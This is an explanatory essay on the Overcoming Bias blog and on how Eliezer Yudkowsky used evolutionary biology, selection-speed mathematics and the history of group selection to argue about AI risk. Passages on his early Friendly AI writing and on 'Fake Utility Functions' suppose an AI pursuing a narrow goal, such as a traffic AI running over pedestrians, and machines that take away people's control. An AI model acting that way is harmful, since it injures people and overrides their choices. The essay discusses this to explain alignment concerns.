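# Overcoming Bias, 2006 to 2008: how a blog on human error linked evolutionary psychology to AI risk

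## The blog, its two main authors and why they wrote about evolution

Overcoming Bias is a blog about the ways human judgement goes wrong. It began in November 2006 as a group project with ties to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, wrote most of the posts for the first two years or so. Both explained human error partly by asking how natural selection had shaped the human mind. Yudkowsky also used the same biology to argue that an artificial mind could be very dangerous to the people who built it.

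A notice of 23 November 2006, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey among the founders and describes the blog as part of the Oxford institute. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to get past their biological limits, so advanced AI was already a familiar subject in this circle. The blog's stated aim did not mention AI. Hanson wrote there that our minds tend towards overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also tend to convince us that we have already corrected for both. He proposed that contributors spend a little less effort on their particular topics and a little more on the general question of how to be less biased. Other subjects were welcome to the extent that they illustrated a bias or its cure, but this condition was applied loosely. Overcoming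 Bias' *About* page mentions a few dozen authors and says that the topics "drifted more widely".

Evolution came up on the blog's first day, 20 November 2006. The second post listed on LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* page is Hanson's "Hide Sociobiology Like Sex?", about whether adults should teach children sooner about sociobiology (an older name for the evolutionary study of social behaviour). Of the 48 posts listed up to 14 December, Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five.

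Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, and the book that later collected his debate with Yudkowsky about AI also lists him as a research associate of the Oxford institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. The institute turned to safety later, as he grew worried about the risks. He became a main author of the blog in August 2007, when he began posting every day on the theory that a daily deadline would make him write faster (Yudkowsky 2008). He reports traffic of around a quarter of a million page views a month, but does not say whether that covers his posts or the whole blog.

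### The biology in brief

The human tendency to hit back when struck can illustrate natural selection. Suppose that people long ago differed in how readily they hit back, that children tended to take after their parents in this, and that bullies preferred victims who did nothing. Those who retaliated would then keep more of their food, live longer on average and leave more children, and after enough generations nearly everyone would have the tendency. In natural selection, organisms differ in traits they can pass on, and the traits that lead to more offspring become common without anyone planning it.

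Biologists call a trait an adaptation if it exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism spreads its genes both by having children and by helping relatives reproduce. According to the condition the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave in 1964, a gene for helping a relative can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness, *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a tendency to join a full brother's fight can spread if he gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses.

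The ancestral environment means the conditions in which this selection took place. For humans that was mostly life in small bands of hunter-gatherers, where the person who hit you today would still be there tomorrow. A driver who rages at a stranger on a motorway gains nothing by it, because the two will never meet again. Evolutionary psychology, the study of mental traits as adaptations to the ancestral environment, explains his rage as a response that deterred repeat attacks within a band, and that he still feels without calculating whether it will deter anyone. Such explanations are easy to invent and hard to test, which is a standing complaint against the field. Yudkowsky took his version of evolutionary psychology largely from a 1992 chapter by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which he cited in each of the three works that joined evolution to AI before the blog existed.

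### What Yudkowsky had written before the blog

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length document that the Singularity Institute published, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what an AI would do if someone walked up and punched it in the nose. He was writing about how to design "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and he thought most people reasoned about such an AI by imagining a human in a metal case.

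He suggested that a very young AI might note that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else. A slightly more experienced one might ask whether the blow served some purpose, and whether it should sometimes punch itself. To decide to hit back, an AI would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, and that the target was "the AI" and not, say, its memory chips. It would need the idea of an opponent, perhaps from chess, and would have to see that striking one attacker changes how others behave later. People skip these steps because they have a reflex. That reflex is complicated machinery that natural selection took a very long time to build, and such machinery does not appear in source code by itself.

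After the punch, he turned to selfishness. Humans have goals that centre on themselves because selection acted mainly on individuals. An AI that nobody had built that way would have no self-interest to suppress. He treated self-serving belief in the same way, with a story about four rivals who want to be chief of a tribe. The rival who honestly overrates himself wins the most support, since he can make grand promises without telling a lie that others might detect. Selection therefore favours sincere self-deception in people. An AI without that history, he wrote, is as likely to slant its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in favour of itself.

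On balance this was a comforting argument. Yudkowsky called the absence of an evolved, self-centred goal system the foundation stone of Friendly AI, and he dismissed the film plot in which resentful machines rebel. He knew that an AI without an evolutionary past would also inherit no kindness, though in 2001 he spent most of his pages on the absence of malice. A traffic-control AI that cared only about congestion might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds, without hatred and with no idea that this was bad. Nor would an AI develop loyalty that outlasts its usefulness unless programmers put it there.

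Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007) sets out a theory of how minds work and explains more of the mechanics of evolution. He asked the reader to imagine that a complete eye needs five parts, each depending on a separate gene, and that each gene is present in 20 per cent of the population. The chance of inheriting all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A complete eye would almost never appear, so selection could hardly favour it. Complicated machinery can evolve only where the parts it depends on are already common, so everyone in a species ends up with nearly the same machinery. The differences people notice in one another are slight variations on that shared design.

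The other half of his argument was that natural selection lacks foresight, so each change has to be useful immediately. He gave the example of the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving one of the spare words a new meaning would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also garble every existing gene that uses that word, unless millions of other changes happened at the same moment. Human engineers routinely plan coordinated changes. Yudkowsky concluded that a deliberately designed mind would be quite unlike an evolved one, and that it could help to redesign itself from early on. He called such a system a seed AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, written in 2008, he sharply criticized this work for recognizing only two categories, evolution and intelligence, which he compared to sorting all fruit into apples and strawberries.

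The third text is the closest to the blog in time and spirit. In June 2006, in an email headed *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky sent several transhumanist and AI mailing lists two chapters for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom was editing, one on the psychology of human error and the other on AI. He advised people to read the chapter on error first, and asked them to link to the new AI chapter from then on instead of *Creating Friendly AI*. He had therefore paired bias with AI risk five months before Overcoming Bias opened, because he expected that a catastrophe, if one came, would come from someone who sincerely misjudged what a machine would do.

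In the August draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) traced that misjudgement to evolution. Humans predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, which worked in the ancestral environment because every powerful mind they met there was human. When they use the same method on other kinds of mind, it gives wrong answers. He pointed to old science-fiction magazine covers on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her, without considering whether a giant insect would share human tastes.

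A 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil provided some experimental support. People who firmly professed that God can attend to many things at once retold stories as if he did one thing at a time. Another group made a similar mistake, though less strongly, about an all-seeing computer called Uncomp. Yudkowsky's remedy was to study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics. Natural selection produces intricate designs without a mind, but biologists had once tried to predict it by asking what they would do in its position. The results were bad enough that others had to correct them from the late 1960s on. The study Yudkowsky cited is good evidence that people project human habits onto machines, but he offered only the history of biology, and no experiment, to show that studying biology stops them from doing so. He thanked Hanson, among others, for comments on the draft.

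### A post that needed a month of other posts

At the end of October 2007, Yudkowsky, by then posting daily, planned a single post called "Fake Utility Functions" to follow "Fake Justification", which he published on 31 October. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. He was responding to people he kept meeting who believed they had found a very simple one, and that everything would turn out well if it were programmed into a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). "Fake Utility Functions" appeared more than a month later, and the evening before, he explained the delay in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007).

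He had wanted an example of people misreading what a simple criterion implies. The best real one he knew came from biology, where some scientists had expected animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group. The story was too long for an aside, so he began a separate post on it. Some hours later he noticed that he was still introducing evolution, so he made the introduction its own post, which grew until he had to split it too.

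After telling the biologists' story, he realized that he had never explained why a simple utility function would not be enough. His answer was that humans want many separate things. To explain why, he needed evolutionary psychology, and before that the point that organisms carry out their evolved habits rather than pursue fitness itself. He also had to distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means. He then wrote several posts on wishes, prompted by how people suppose that a short instruction, such as to get one's mother out of a burning building, contains all the motives behind a rescue. Finally, he turned to the psychology of enthusiasm to explain how someone who likes an idea keeps finding more virtues in it.

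LessWrong keeps the posts with their times in Universal Time, which is why an evening post in the United States can carry the next day's date. They ran in this order:

- **1 November:** "Fake Justification"
- **2–3 November:** "An Alien God"; "The Wonder of Evolution"; "Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)"
- **4–6 November:** "Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound"; "Beware of Stephen J. Gould"
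- **7 November:** "The Tragedy of Group Selectionism"
- **8–10 November:** "Fake Selfishness"; "Fake Morality"; "Fake Optimization Criteria"
- **11–13 November:** "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers"; "Evolutionary Psychology"; "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism"; "Thou Art Godshatter"
- **15–17 November:** "Terminal Values and Instrumental Values"; "Evolving to Extinction"; "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices"; "The Simple Math of Everything"
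- **19–21 November:** "Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You"; "Artificial Addition"; "Truly Part Of You"
- **22–26 November:** "Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)"; "Leaky Generalizations"; "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"; "Lost Purposes"; "Purpose and Pragmatism"
- **27 November to early December:** "The Affect Heuristic" and the other posts on enthusiasm
- **6 December:** "Fake Fake Utility Functions"; "Fake Utility Functions"

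All of this is Yudkowsky's own explanation, written as the series ended. It is good evidence of what he said he had been doing, but weaker evidence of what he intended on 1 November. A reader that month would have seen a series on evolution with no stated purpose. The dates do fit his account, which covers all but four of his thirty posts in the archive for November. One of the four is a Halloween joke. Two others, on the speed limit of natural selection and on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, are about evolution, so he wrote rather more about biology than his argument about AI required.

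He tells it as a comedy of bad planning, and he probably did improvise the order and length of the series, but its purpose seems older. In the middle of the story he remarks that some familiarity with evolution would help "shake people loose of their human assumptions" when they tried to picture a nonhuman optimization process (his term for anything that steers outcomes into a narrow range, whether or not it has a mind). He had given the same advice, for the same reason, in the draft chapter fifteen months earlier. He also said that the delayed post was one of many relevant to his AI work rather than a climax, and that he would have had to write the preliminary material eventually anyway.

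Some readers were delighted and asked for a book. One found the month interesting but thought the blog might have been more enjoyable when it was only about overcoming bias, and suggested that Yudkowsky might want his own blog. In early 2009 he left for LessWrong, a new community site.

### What the post finally argued

*Fake Utility Functions* (2007) appeared about ten hours after the apology for its absence. In it, Yudkowsky took part of the blame for the error it criticized. He had earlier called an AI's ultimate goal its "supergoal", meaning only the goal from which its other goals derive, but some readers took the word as an invitation to look for the greatest goal of all.

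He mainly argued that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that one capturing what humans value would need a great many. He explained this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a thing exactly, and held that no short program could reproduce human values. A mother does not derive her love for her daughter from some more basic principle, he argued, and the same is true of the rest of what he called "a thousand shards of desire". Expecting a simple function to capture them all was like expecting to compress a large computer file to ten bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 different files. He also argued that getting most of the values right would not be enough. His example was Jack Williamson's old science-fiction story "With Folded Hands", in which machines provide everything people want except control over their own lives.

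In the post, Yudkowsky offered a test for anyone who proposes a single principle. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence should maximize complexity, and an objector asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children. The proposer answers that the machine would encourage the relationship because it is complex. Yudkowsky had two replies. First, a machine that maximized complexity would look for anything more complex than that relationship and make that instead. Second, the proposer has the justification backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters only because it is complex, and that nobody should mind losing it if it became simpler. Hardly anyone says this. People offer the love as a reason to like the principle, which shows that they already valued the love.

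That is a good test of whether someone means what they say, but it does not prove that no short formula exists. To argue that, Yudkowsky relied on the claim that human desires are many and do not reduce to one another, which he called a known fact about people. The month of evolution posts was meant to make this claim believable. But a description of what people want does not settle what they ought to want, and one commenter objected on this point. He had tried to compress his own morality into a few explicit principles, and where the two disagreed, he often found that he needed to change the morality rather than the principles.

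Other commenters granted that human values are complicated but asked why anyone should have to write them down. They suggested that an AI might work from a rough idea of what people want and ask when in doubt, as an employee does with a boss, or that it might learn morals through some kind of upbringing, as children do. The post does not answer this, and Yudkowsky had added a note at the end saying it was too early to discuss Friendly AI as such on the blog. When a reader asked whether the conclusion would be to keep plenty of unmodified humans around to keep telling the machine what they want, he replied that spoken instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it did not already know what people wanted. He added that there was no grand conclusion to come, and that his main difficulty in discussing Friendly AI had always been getting people to understand the question.

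## Evolution described as a designer without a mind

Yudkowsky opened his month on evolution with the old puzzle of why living things look designed. In *An Alien God* (2007), he noted that a rabbit's legs seem made for running and a fox's jaws for tearing, and he conceded that a creator was a reasonable explanation before Darwin. But the designs work against each other. Foxes seem well made for catching rabbits, and rabbits for escaping foxes, whereas nobody designs a toaster with one part to send electricity to the coils and another to stop it.

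A commenter objected that toasters do have a part that cuts the power, a thermostat that releases a latch. Yudkowsky answered that the rest of the toaster does not then reroute the current. Foxes and rabbits do keep working against each other, because each species has its own gene pool, meaning all the copies of genes in a breeding population. Genes that build better hunters become more common among foxes, genes that build better runners become more common among rabbits, and nothing reconciles the two. This is why he often wrote of "evolutions" in the plural.

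### Nobody to persuade

The biologist George Williams had remarked that many people think a rattlesnake has a rattle for their benefit. Yudkowsky used this example to explain why natural selection could not produce a rattle that serves only humans. A gene for a slightly better rattle can spread only if it leads to more copies of itself among rattlesnakes, perhaps because large animals avoid treading on a snake they can hear, or because they attack the noisy end and miss the head. Warning passing humans would favor the gene only if it also helped the snake. He thought that many people who accept evolution still get this wrong because they ask whether a gene is "helpful" without asking what it helps. Readers offered more explanations for the rattle, such as that it saves venom, until one of them complained, fairly, that all these explanations came after the fact. Yudkowsky's argument does not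 show which of them is correct.

The human retina illustrates evolution's lack of foresight. Its light-sensitive cells lie at the back, and the nerves come out at the front and have to pass back through the retina, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals have retinas with the nerves behind the light-sensitive cells. An engineer could turn the cells around and reroute the nerves in one revision, but no single mutation does both. An animal with only half the change would be blind and leave few descendants, even if the full change would have produced a better eye.

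Yudkowsky then gave examples of cruelty in nature. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars, which their larvae then eat alive. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. Anaesthetising the caterpillar would barely affect the wasp's reproduction, and a quick death for an elephant that has finished breeding would not reduce the spread of its genes at all. Two people could very easily agree to such changes. But a gene for a gentle death does not become more common just because it is harmless, and, as he put it, "There's no one to argue with." He thought that people who forget this tend to start with the improvements they would like and then look for reasons why these would help an animal reproduce, much as an employee presents a favourite project as good for the boss. Some professional biologists had made that mistake about animal breeding, and he described their case a few days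 later.

In *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007), Yudkowsky explained how a process with these limits can still produce an eye. A simple gene A, useful by itself, spreads until everyone has it. A gene B that is useful only alongside A can then spread, because A is always there. Then a new version of A arises that depends on B. After enough rounds, removing any one part breaks the whole machine, although every step was small and useful when it happened. He thought the remarkable thing was that this works at all, and he warned readers not to overpraise evolution to annoy creationists. Biologists know fairly exactly what it can do, he wrote, and any praise beyond that is inaccurate.

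### How slowly a useful gene spreads

The next post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), quantified those limits with two standard formulas. Suppose a mutation produces one copy of a new gene in a population of *N* individuals, and carriers leave on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others leave, so that *s* is the gene's advantage. The gene's chance of spreading through the whole population is roughly 2*s*, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where ln is the natural logarithm. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is about 6 per cent and the time about 768 generations, or around 19,000 years for humans at 25 years a generation.

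The first result means that even a useful gene usually disappears. In the first few generations, its only carriers may die young or happen not to pass it on. Let *p* be the chance that a single copy founds a line that never dies out. That copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, averaging 1 + *s*. The original line dies out only if the line from each of those copies does. If the number of copies follows the usual Poisson distribution, this gives the equation 1 − *p* = e^(−(1+*s*)*p*). For small *s*, *p* is close to 2*s*. When *p* is 6 per cent, the same mutation has to occur about 17 times, on average, before one copy takes hold.

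The second result is easiest to see in terms of odds. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + *s*. To go from one carrier per 100,000 non-carriers to 100,000 carriers per non-carrier, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰, which takes about 768 generations at 3 per cent a generation. Population size matters little, since a population of 500,000 would take 875 generations.

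Both formulas assume a large, well-mixed population of constant size and a small advantage that does not change over time or depend on an individual's other genes. Yudkowsky drew a large conclusion from this slowness, citing the biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark at a dinner that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. But the formulas describe one gene at a time, so they cannot be used to determine how many genes can spread together. Yudkowsky tried to work that out the next day and made a mistake.

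### The 25-megabyte ceiling

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that a mammal's genome can hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He measured selection in bits, where one bit rules out half of a set of possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average two of the 16 breed, so selection has picked one in eight, or three bits. For mammals he estimated about one bit per generation, shared by every gene under selection in the population.

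Yudkowsky next applied a rule of thumb, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills anyone, so removing it also takes one death on average. Protecting a minor gene therefore takes as many deaths as protecting a vital one. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base (a single letter of the genetic text) in 100 million each generation. If selection can remove only about one error per generation, Yudkowsky reasoned, it can protect only about 100 million bases. Each base is one of four letters and so holds two bits, which gives a total of 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. The human genome has about three billion bases, so nearly all of it would have to be junk, meaning DNA whose exact sequence makes no difference.

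The computer scientist Scott Aaronson first objected that Yudkowsky had confused two kinds of information, then wrote that he had misread the argument and found it much stronger than he had thought. He asked whether genomes might use codes that detect and repair errors, as computers do, but doubted that evolution had found such a scheme. If the argument was right, he added, either it should not be so hard for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, or 25 megabytes was enough for almost anything. Yudkowsky joked in reply that, by an amazing coincidence, he worked in artificial intelligence. The joke suggests that he wanted the number because building a mind looks less daunting if a brain takes little information to specify.

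A different objection showed that the calculation was wrong. A commenter called Fly described two stags, one with many good genes and one with many bad ones. When the second fails to mate, that single "death" removes many bad mutations at once. Another commenter, Cyan, pointed to a paper by the physicist David MacKay, who had found that sex lets a population gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

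Yudkowsky found MacKay's logic "disturbingly persuasive" and wrote a simulation to test it. The result did not match his own argument. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the simulation to run faster and tried it on 1,000 organisms with 1,000 genes each, at different mutation rates. Yudkowsky's argument implied that the number of genes selection could keep intact would be proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the mutation rate, but in Wei Dai's runs it was proportional to 1/*m*². When another commenter switched the program to asexual reproduction, the organisms could maintain much less information.

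Sex shuffles genes, so some offspring get many more harmful mutations than others. If the average individual has *n* harmful mutations, the better and worse halves of the population differ by roughly √*n*, and removing the worse half lowers the average by about that much. Selection can therefore offset about √*n* new mutations per generation, whereas Yudkowsky had assumed about one. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the ceiling rises from 10⁸ bases to about 10¹⁶, over three million times the size of the human genome, which is too high to be a practical limit. This calculation assumes random mating and perfect removal of the worse half in every generation, which greatly simplifies what happens in nature.

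Wei Dai offered an analogy to explain how one bit of selection can do so much. Alice is guessing the answers to a true-or-false test of 100 questions, and a friend who has seen the answers can send her one bit. If he tells her the answer to one question, she can expect 50.5 marks. If he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer throughout, she can expect about 54. One bit can improve many answers slightly, even though she does not know which ones.

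Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the post. His later wiki summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, says that the mathematical argument failed because, as Fly had pointed out, one death can eliminate more than one mutation. He thought the error affected only his own calculation. He still trusted the idea of some limit, which came from earlier biologists, including Williams and Motoo Kimura. He was less sure of Robert Worden's 1995 paper, his source for the figure of about one bit per generation, and said it must be wrong or rest on extra assumptions.

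### What population genetics holds now

Worden (2022) defends his result in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. He explains that his limit of log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is here the number of offspring per couple, applies to information expressed in bodies and behaviour, not to letters of DNA. He also calls MacKay's model absurd because it adds up the effects of good genes. He argues that the effects should at least multiply, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails. This objection is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's model keeps the fitter half of each generation, and ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by a sum of logarithms. He makes a stronger point about proteins, whose folding depends on many parts of the sequence at once.

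Current theory supports the commenters on the main question. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), a population genetics paper, describes two early limits, one on how fast selection can add information and one on how much it can maintain. The second limit is about 1/*μ* functional sites, where *μ* is the mutation rate, and it is the ceiling Yudkowsky calculated. Later work showed that populations can exceed both limits, notably when they reproduce sexually. The paper also proves a general limit on how fast information can accumulate, so a speed limit remains in another form.

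Whether harmful mutations limit how much of the genome can be functional depends on how harmful they are. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) consider how fit the fittest individual would have to be. They find that the variance of the logarithm of fitness across a population is *nus*, where *n* is the number of functional bases, *u* is the rate of harmful mutation per base and *s* is the harm each mutation does. Suppose that all three billion bases were functional and *u* were 10⁻⁸. If each mutation reduced fitness by 0.1 per cent, the fittest person in a billion would leave roughly three times the average number of offspring, which is believable. If each reduced it by 1 per cent, that person would have to leave an implausible 27 times the average or so.

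Direct measurements suggest that most human DNA is not under selection. Geneticists compare species and look for bases that have changed less than chance would predict, a sign that selection has been removing mutations there. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014) estimates the share under selection at 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* (2023), which compares 240 mammals, puts it at about 13 per cent. The ENCODE project's well-known figure of 80 per cent counts biochemical activity, a much looser test.

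So Yudkowsky was probably right that most of the genome is junk in his sense, but even the lowest of these estimates comes to over 200 million bases, twice his upper limit. Converting such counts into megabytes is also risky. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a model in which every gene site affects how all the others work. In this model, a genome of five million bases stops evolving after about 17 useful mutations, because any further single change would be harmful. A geneticist counting protected bases would credit selection with ten million bits, even though selection had left nearly all of the sequence unchanged.

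### Why competition is not enough

Two weeks after the speed-limit post, Yudkowsky used safer mathematics to argue against the idea that natural selection will go on forever, whatever replaces biology. Perry Metzger had written that selection follows wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky asked how much selection would occur under those conditions. He used the Price equation, which in its simplest form is Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*). Here *z* is a trait, Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and *w* is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much *w* and *z* vary together.

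Suppose half a population is 180 cm tall and half 170 cm, and the tall half have a relative fitness of 1.1 and the short half 0.9. Each person is 5 cm from the average height and 0.1 from the average fitness, so the covariance is 0.5 cm. Average height rises by that much per generation if children are exactly as tall as their parents. If the halves differ by only 1 cm, height predicts the number of children just as well, but the average rises by only 0.05 cm. Selection therefore needs real differences in both the trait and reproduction, as well as reliable inheritance. To build anything complicated, it also needs the same link between trait and reproduction to last over many generations.

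Companies mostly lack the inheritance that cumulative selection needs. Much of a firm's character comes from the people who run it, and a new subsidiary does not get a copy of the chief executive. If a company barely resembles its great-great-grandparent, only about four generations of selection can build up. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compared this to stars exploding early, which removes them from the night sky without making future stars last longer. He attributed the complicated features of companies to people who had thought of them. One commenter replied that firms also copy each other's successful ideas without reproducing. The equation does not rule that out, so companies might still accumulate improvements, though differently from animals.

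Yudkowsky expected nanodevices, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves, to vary too little to evolve. They could copy their instructions almost perfectly, and their makers could encrypt the instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble them all and leave the copy unable to work. The devices would also soon run out of material. Even if each were a single atom, they would use up the Earth in fewer than 170 doublings, far short of the 768 generations that one useful gene needs to spread in the earlier example.

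One commenter accepted the argument but saw a gap in it. If a mutation broke the switch that stops a device from copying itself, the device's descendants could multiply without limit after only one step of selection, with no complex new machinery. The objection is a good one, because Yudkowsky's conditions explain when selection can build intricate designs, and a process can do great harm without building any. He had partly made the point himself, since his greatest fear about such machines was that they might eat the whole Earth and then never develop into anything more interesting.

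### A gene that ruins its population

Because the Price equation uses relative fitness, a gene does not become more common by helping all its rivals equally. Yudkowsky gave an example in *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), which he wrote to correct the common belief that animals breed for the good of their species. He imagined a "Frodo gene" that makes its carrier die to save the entire species. Everyone else survives, including those without the gene, so the gene becomes rarer. If such emergencies keep happening, the gene disappears and the species then dies out.

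Actual sex ratios show the same thing. If each mother in one group has two sons and two daughters, and each mother in another has one son and three daughters, the second group will have 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren. Yet most species produce about equal numbers of each sex. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more children than the average female. A mother who produces sons then gets more grandchildren than her neighbours, and genes for having sons spread until males are no longer scarce.

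Some genes bias the shuffle that normally gives each of a parent's two gene copies an even chance of being inherited. Yudkowsky described a gene on the Y chromosome of some mice that makes a father have only sons, all of whom inherit it. (The best-studied gene of this kind in mice is not on a sex chromosome, but his reasoning does not depend on the species.) If ordinary fathers have two sons and two daughters, a carrier has four sons, so carriers double relative to other males every generation. Starting in one male in 50,000, the gene would reach nearly all males in about 31 generations. As it spreads, females become rare and the population shrinks, but this doesn't slow the gene down, because carriers find mates as easily as other males do. In a single well-mixed population, the gene would spread until no females were left.

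Cancer follows the same pattern within a body, as cells that divide without restraint outgrow the others until the body dies. Yudkowsky also extended the idea to people. In one experiment, 85 per cent of lone bystanders helped a student who seemed to be having a seizure, but a group of five helped only 31 per cent of the time. He speculated that evolution had favoured waiting for someone else to step forward, and that humanity might die out because too few people were dealing with threats to the whole species. He gave no evidence that genes explain why people hold back in groups.

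### A god as a teaching device

*An Alien God* ends by comparing evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. Yudkowsky's later wiki summary, *Evolution As Alien God*, explains that telling people evolution has no mind does not stop them from picturing a kindly spirit that improves species. So he asked them to consider what kind of god would install the retina backwards, let elephants starve and take a million years over a new design. He wanted to show that something can shape the whole living world without being wise, kind or even hostile. He also gave readers a reason for confidence, which is that a planning mind can outwit such a maker.

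One commenter called the comparison brilliant and said he had never seen the problem evolution poses for religion put that way. Another agreed with the post until it compared evolution to a god, and warned that religious readers would seize on the metaphor, as they had with Einstein's. A blogger did much the same that day in *Evolution as God?* (2007), taking the passage as a claim about ultimate origins and demanding to know where matter and the laws of physics had come from. Yudkowsky had offered no answer to that, and in his next post he wrote that evolution does not explain even the first self-replicating molecule.

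The image can also mislead readers who have no interest in theology, because a god is a single being that wants something. Yudkowsky guarded against the idea of a single being by insisting on many evolutions, but he guarded less well against the idea of wanting. Later that month, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he wrote that within each species the blind idiot god is "purely obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness". No such obsession exists in nature, only genes that become more or less common, and the mouse gene shows that a gene can spread while its carriers die out. The comparison with a powerful machine is also looser than the image suggests. Nobody can persuade evolution to spare the elephants because it cannot understand a request, whereas an intelligent machine might understand one well, and whether it complied would depend on its goals.

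## The biologists who expected animals to limit their own breeding

Yudkowsky had begun his month of posts on evolution to write *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, which appeared on 7 November 2007. In it, he described biologists who, before the mid-1960s, expected predators to limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. He named Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and V. C. Wynne-Edwards.

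Wynne-Edwards, a zoologist, made the best-known version of the argument. According to Tooby in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, he thought many animals had evolved to sacrifice some of their own reproduction so that the local group would not outgrow its food supply. Sinervo explains the reasoning in the course notes *Levels of Selection* (1997). Groups that breed without limit exhaust their food supply and die out, while groups whose members hold back survive. If parents pass on the tendency to hold back, it can become common even though each animal that has it leaves fewer offspring than it could. Biologists call this process group selection.

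### Why restraint usually loses

Suppose 100 foxes live in one valley. Ninety restrain their breeding and raise two cubs each, and the other ten raise three each. If the young breed as their parents did and the old foxes die, the next generation has 180 restrained foxes and 30 unrestrained ones. The unrestrained share has risen from 10 per cent to about 14, and after ten generations it is about 86 per cent. Famine does not reverse this, because hunger kills both kinds at the same rate. Any cub can catch the rabbits that restrained foxes leave alone, and a growing share of the cubs have unrestrained parents.

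Group selection needs more than one valley. Suppose two valleys each have 100 foxes, of which 80 are restrained in the first valley and 20 in the second. Food lasts longer in the first valley, so restrained foxes there leave 2 cubs on average and unrestrained foxes leave 2.2. In the second valley, they leave 1 and 1.1. The restrained share falls from 80 to 78 per cent in the first valley and from 20 to under 19 per cent in the second. But the first valley now has 204 foxes and the second only 108, so the restrained share of all foxes has risen from 50 to 58 per cent.

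This cannot last if the valleys stay separate, because restraint is declining in each one. The foxes have to keep forming new groups, and some of those groups must have many more restrained foxes than others. If the foxes mix so thoroughly that half the foxes in each valley are restrained, the advantage disappears and restraint declines everywhere.

Yudkowsky gave the general condition as *C*/*B* < *F*<sub>ST</sub>, where *C* is what a fox loses by restraint, *B* is what its neighbours gain, and *F*<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between the fox and the neighbours who benefit. This is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with neighbours in place of a brother. If holding back means one fewer cub for a fox and saves four cubs for its neighbours, the neighbours must on average be more closely related to it than half-siblings are. The book version of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* on Read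 the Sequences cites, in its notes, a 1975 paper for the condition by David Sloan Wilson, one of the best-known defenders of group selection.

A simulation that Yudkowsky cited suggests how hard the condition is to meet. Altruism reduced its carriers' fitness by 3 per cent, and groups made up entirely of altruists did twice as well as entirely selfish ones. Each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups filled a fifth of the places left by deaths. Altruists and selfish individuals both survived with these settings, but the altruists died out when the group size rose to 50 or the fitness loss rose to 6 per cent. When the loss was above 10 per cent, altruism needed groups of only about five to survive. Sinervo adds that timing is also a problem, because individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out or replace one another.

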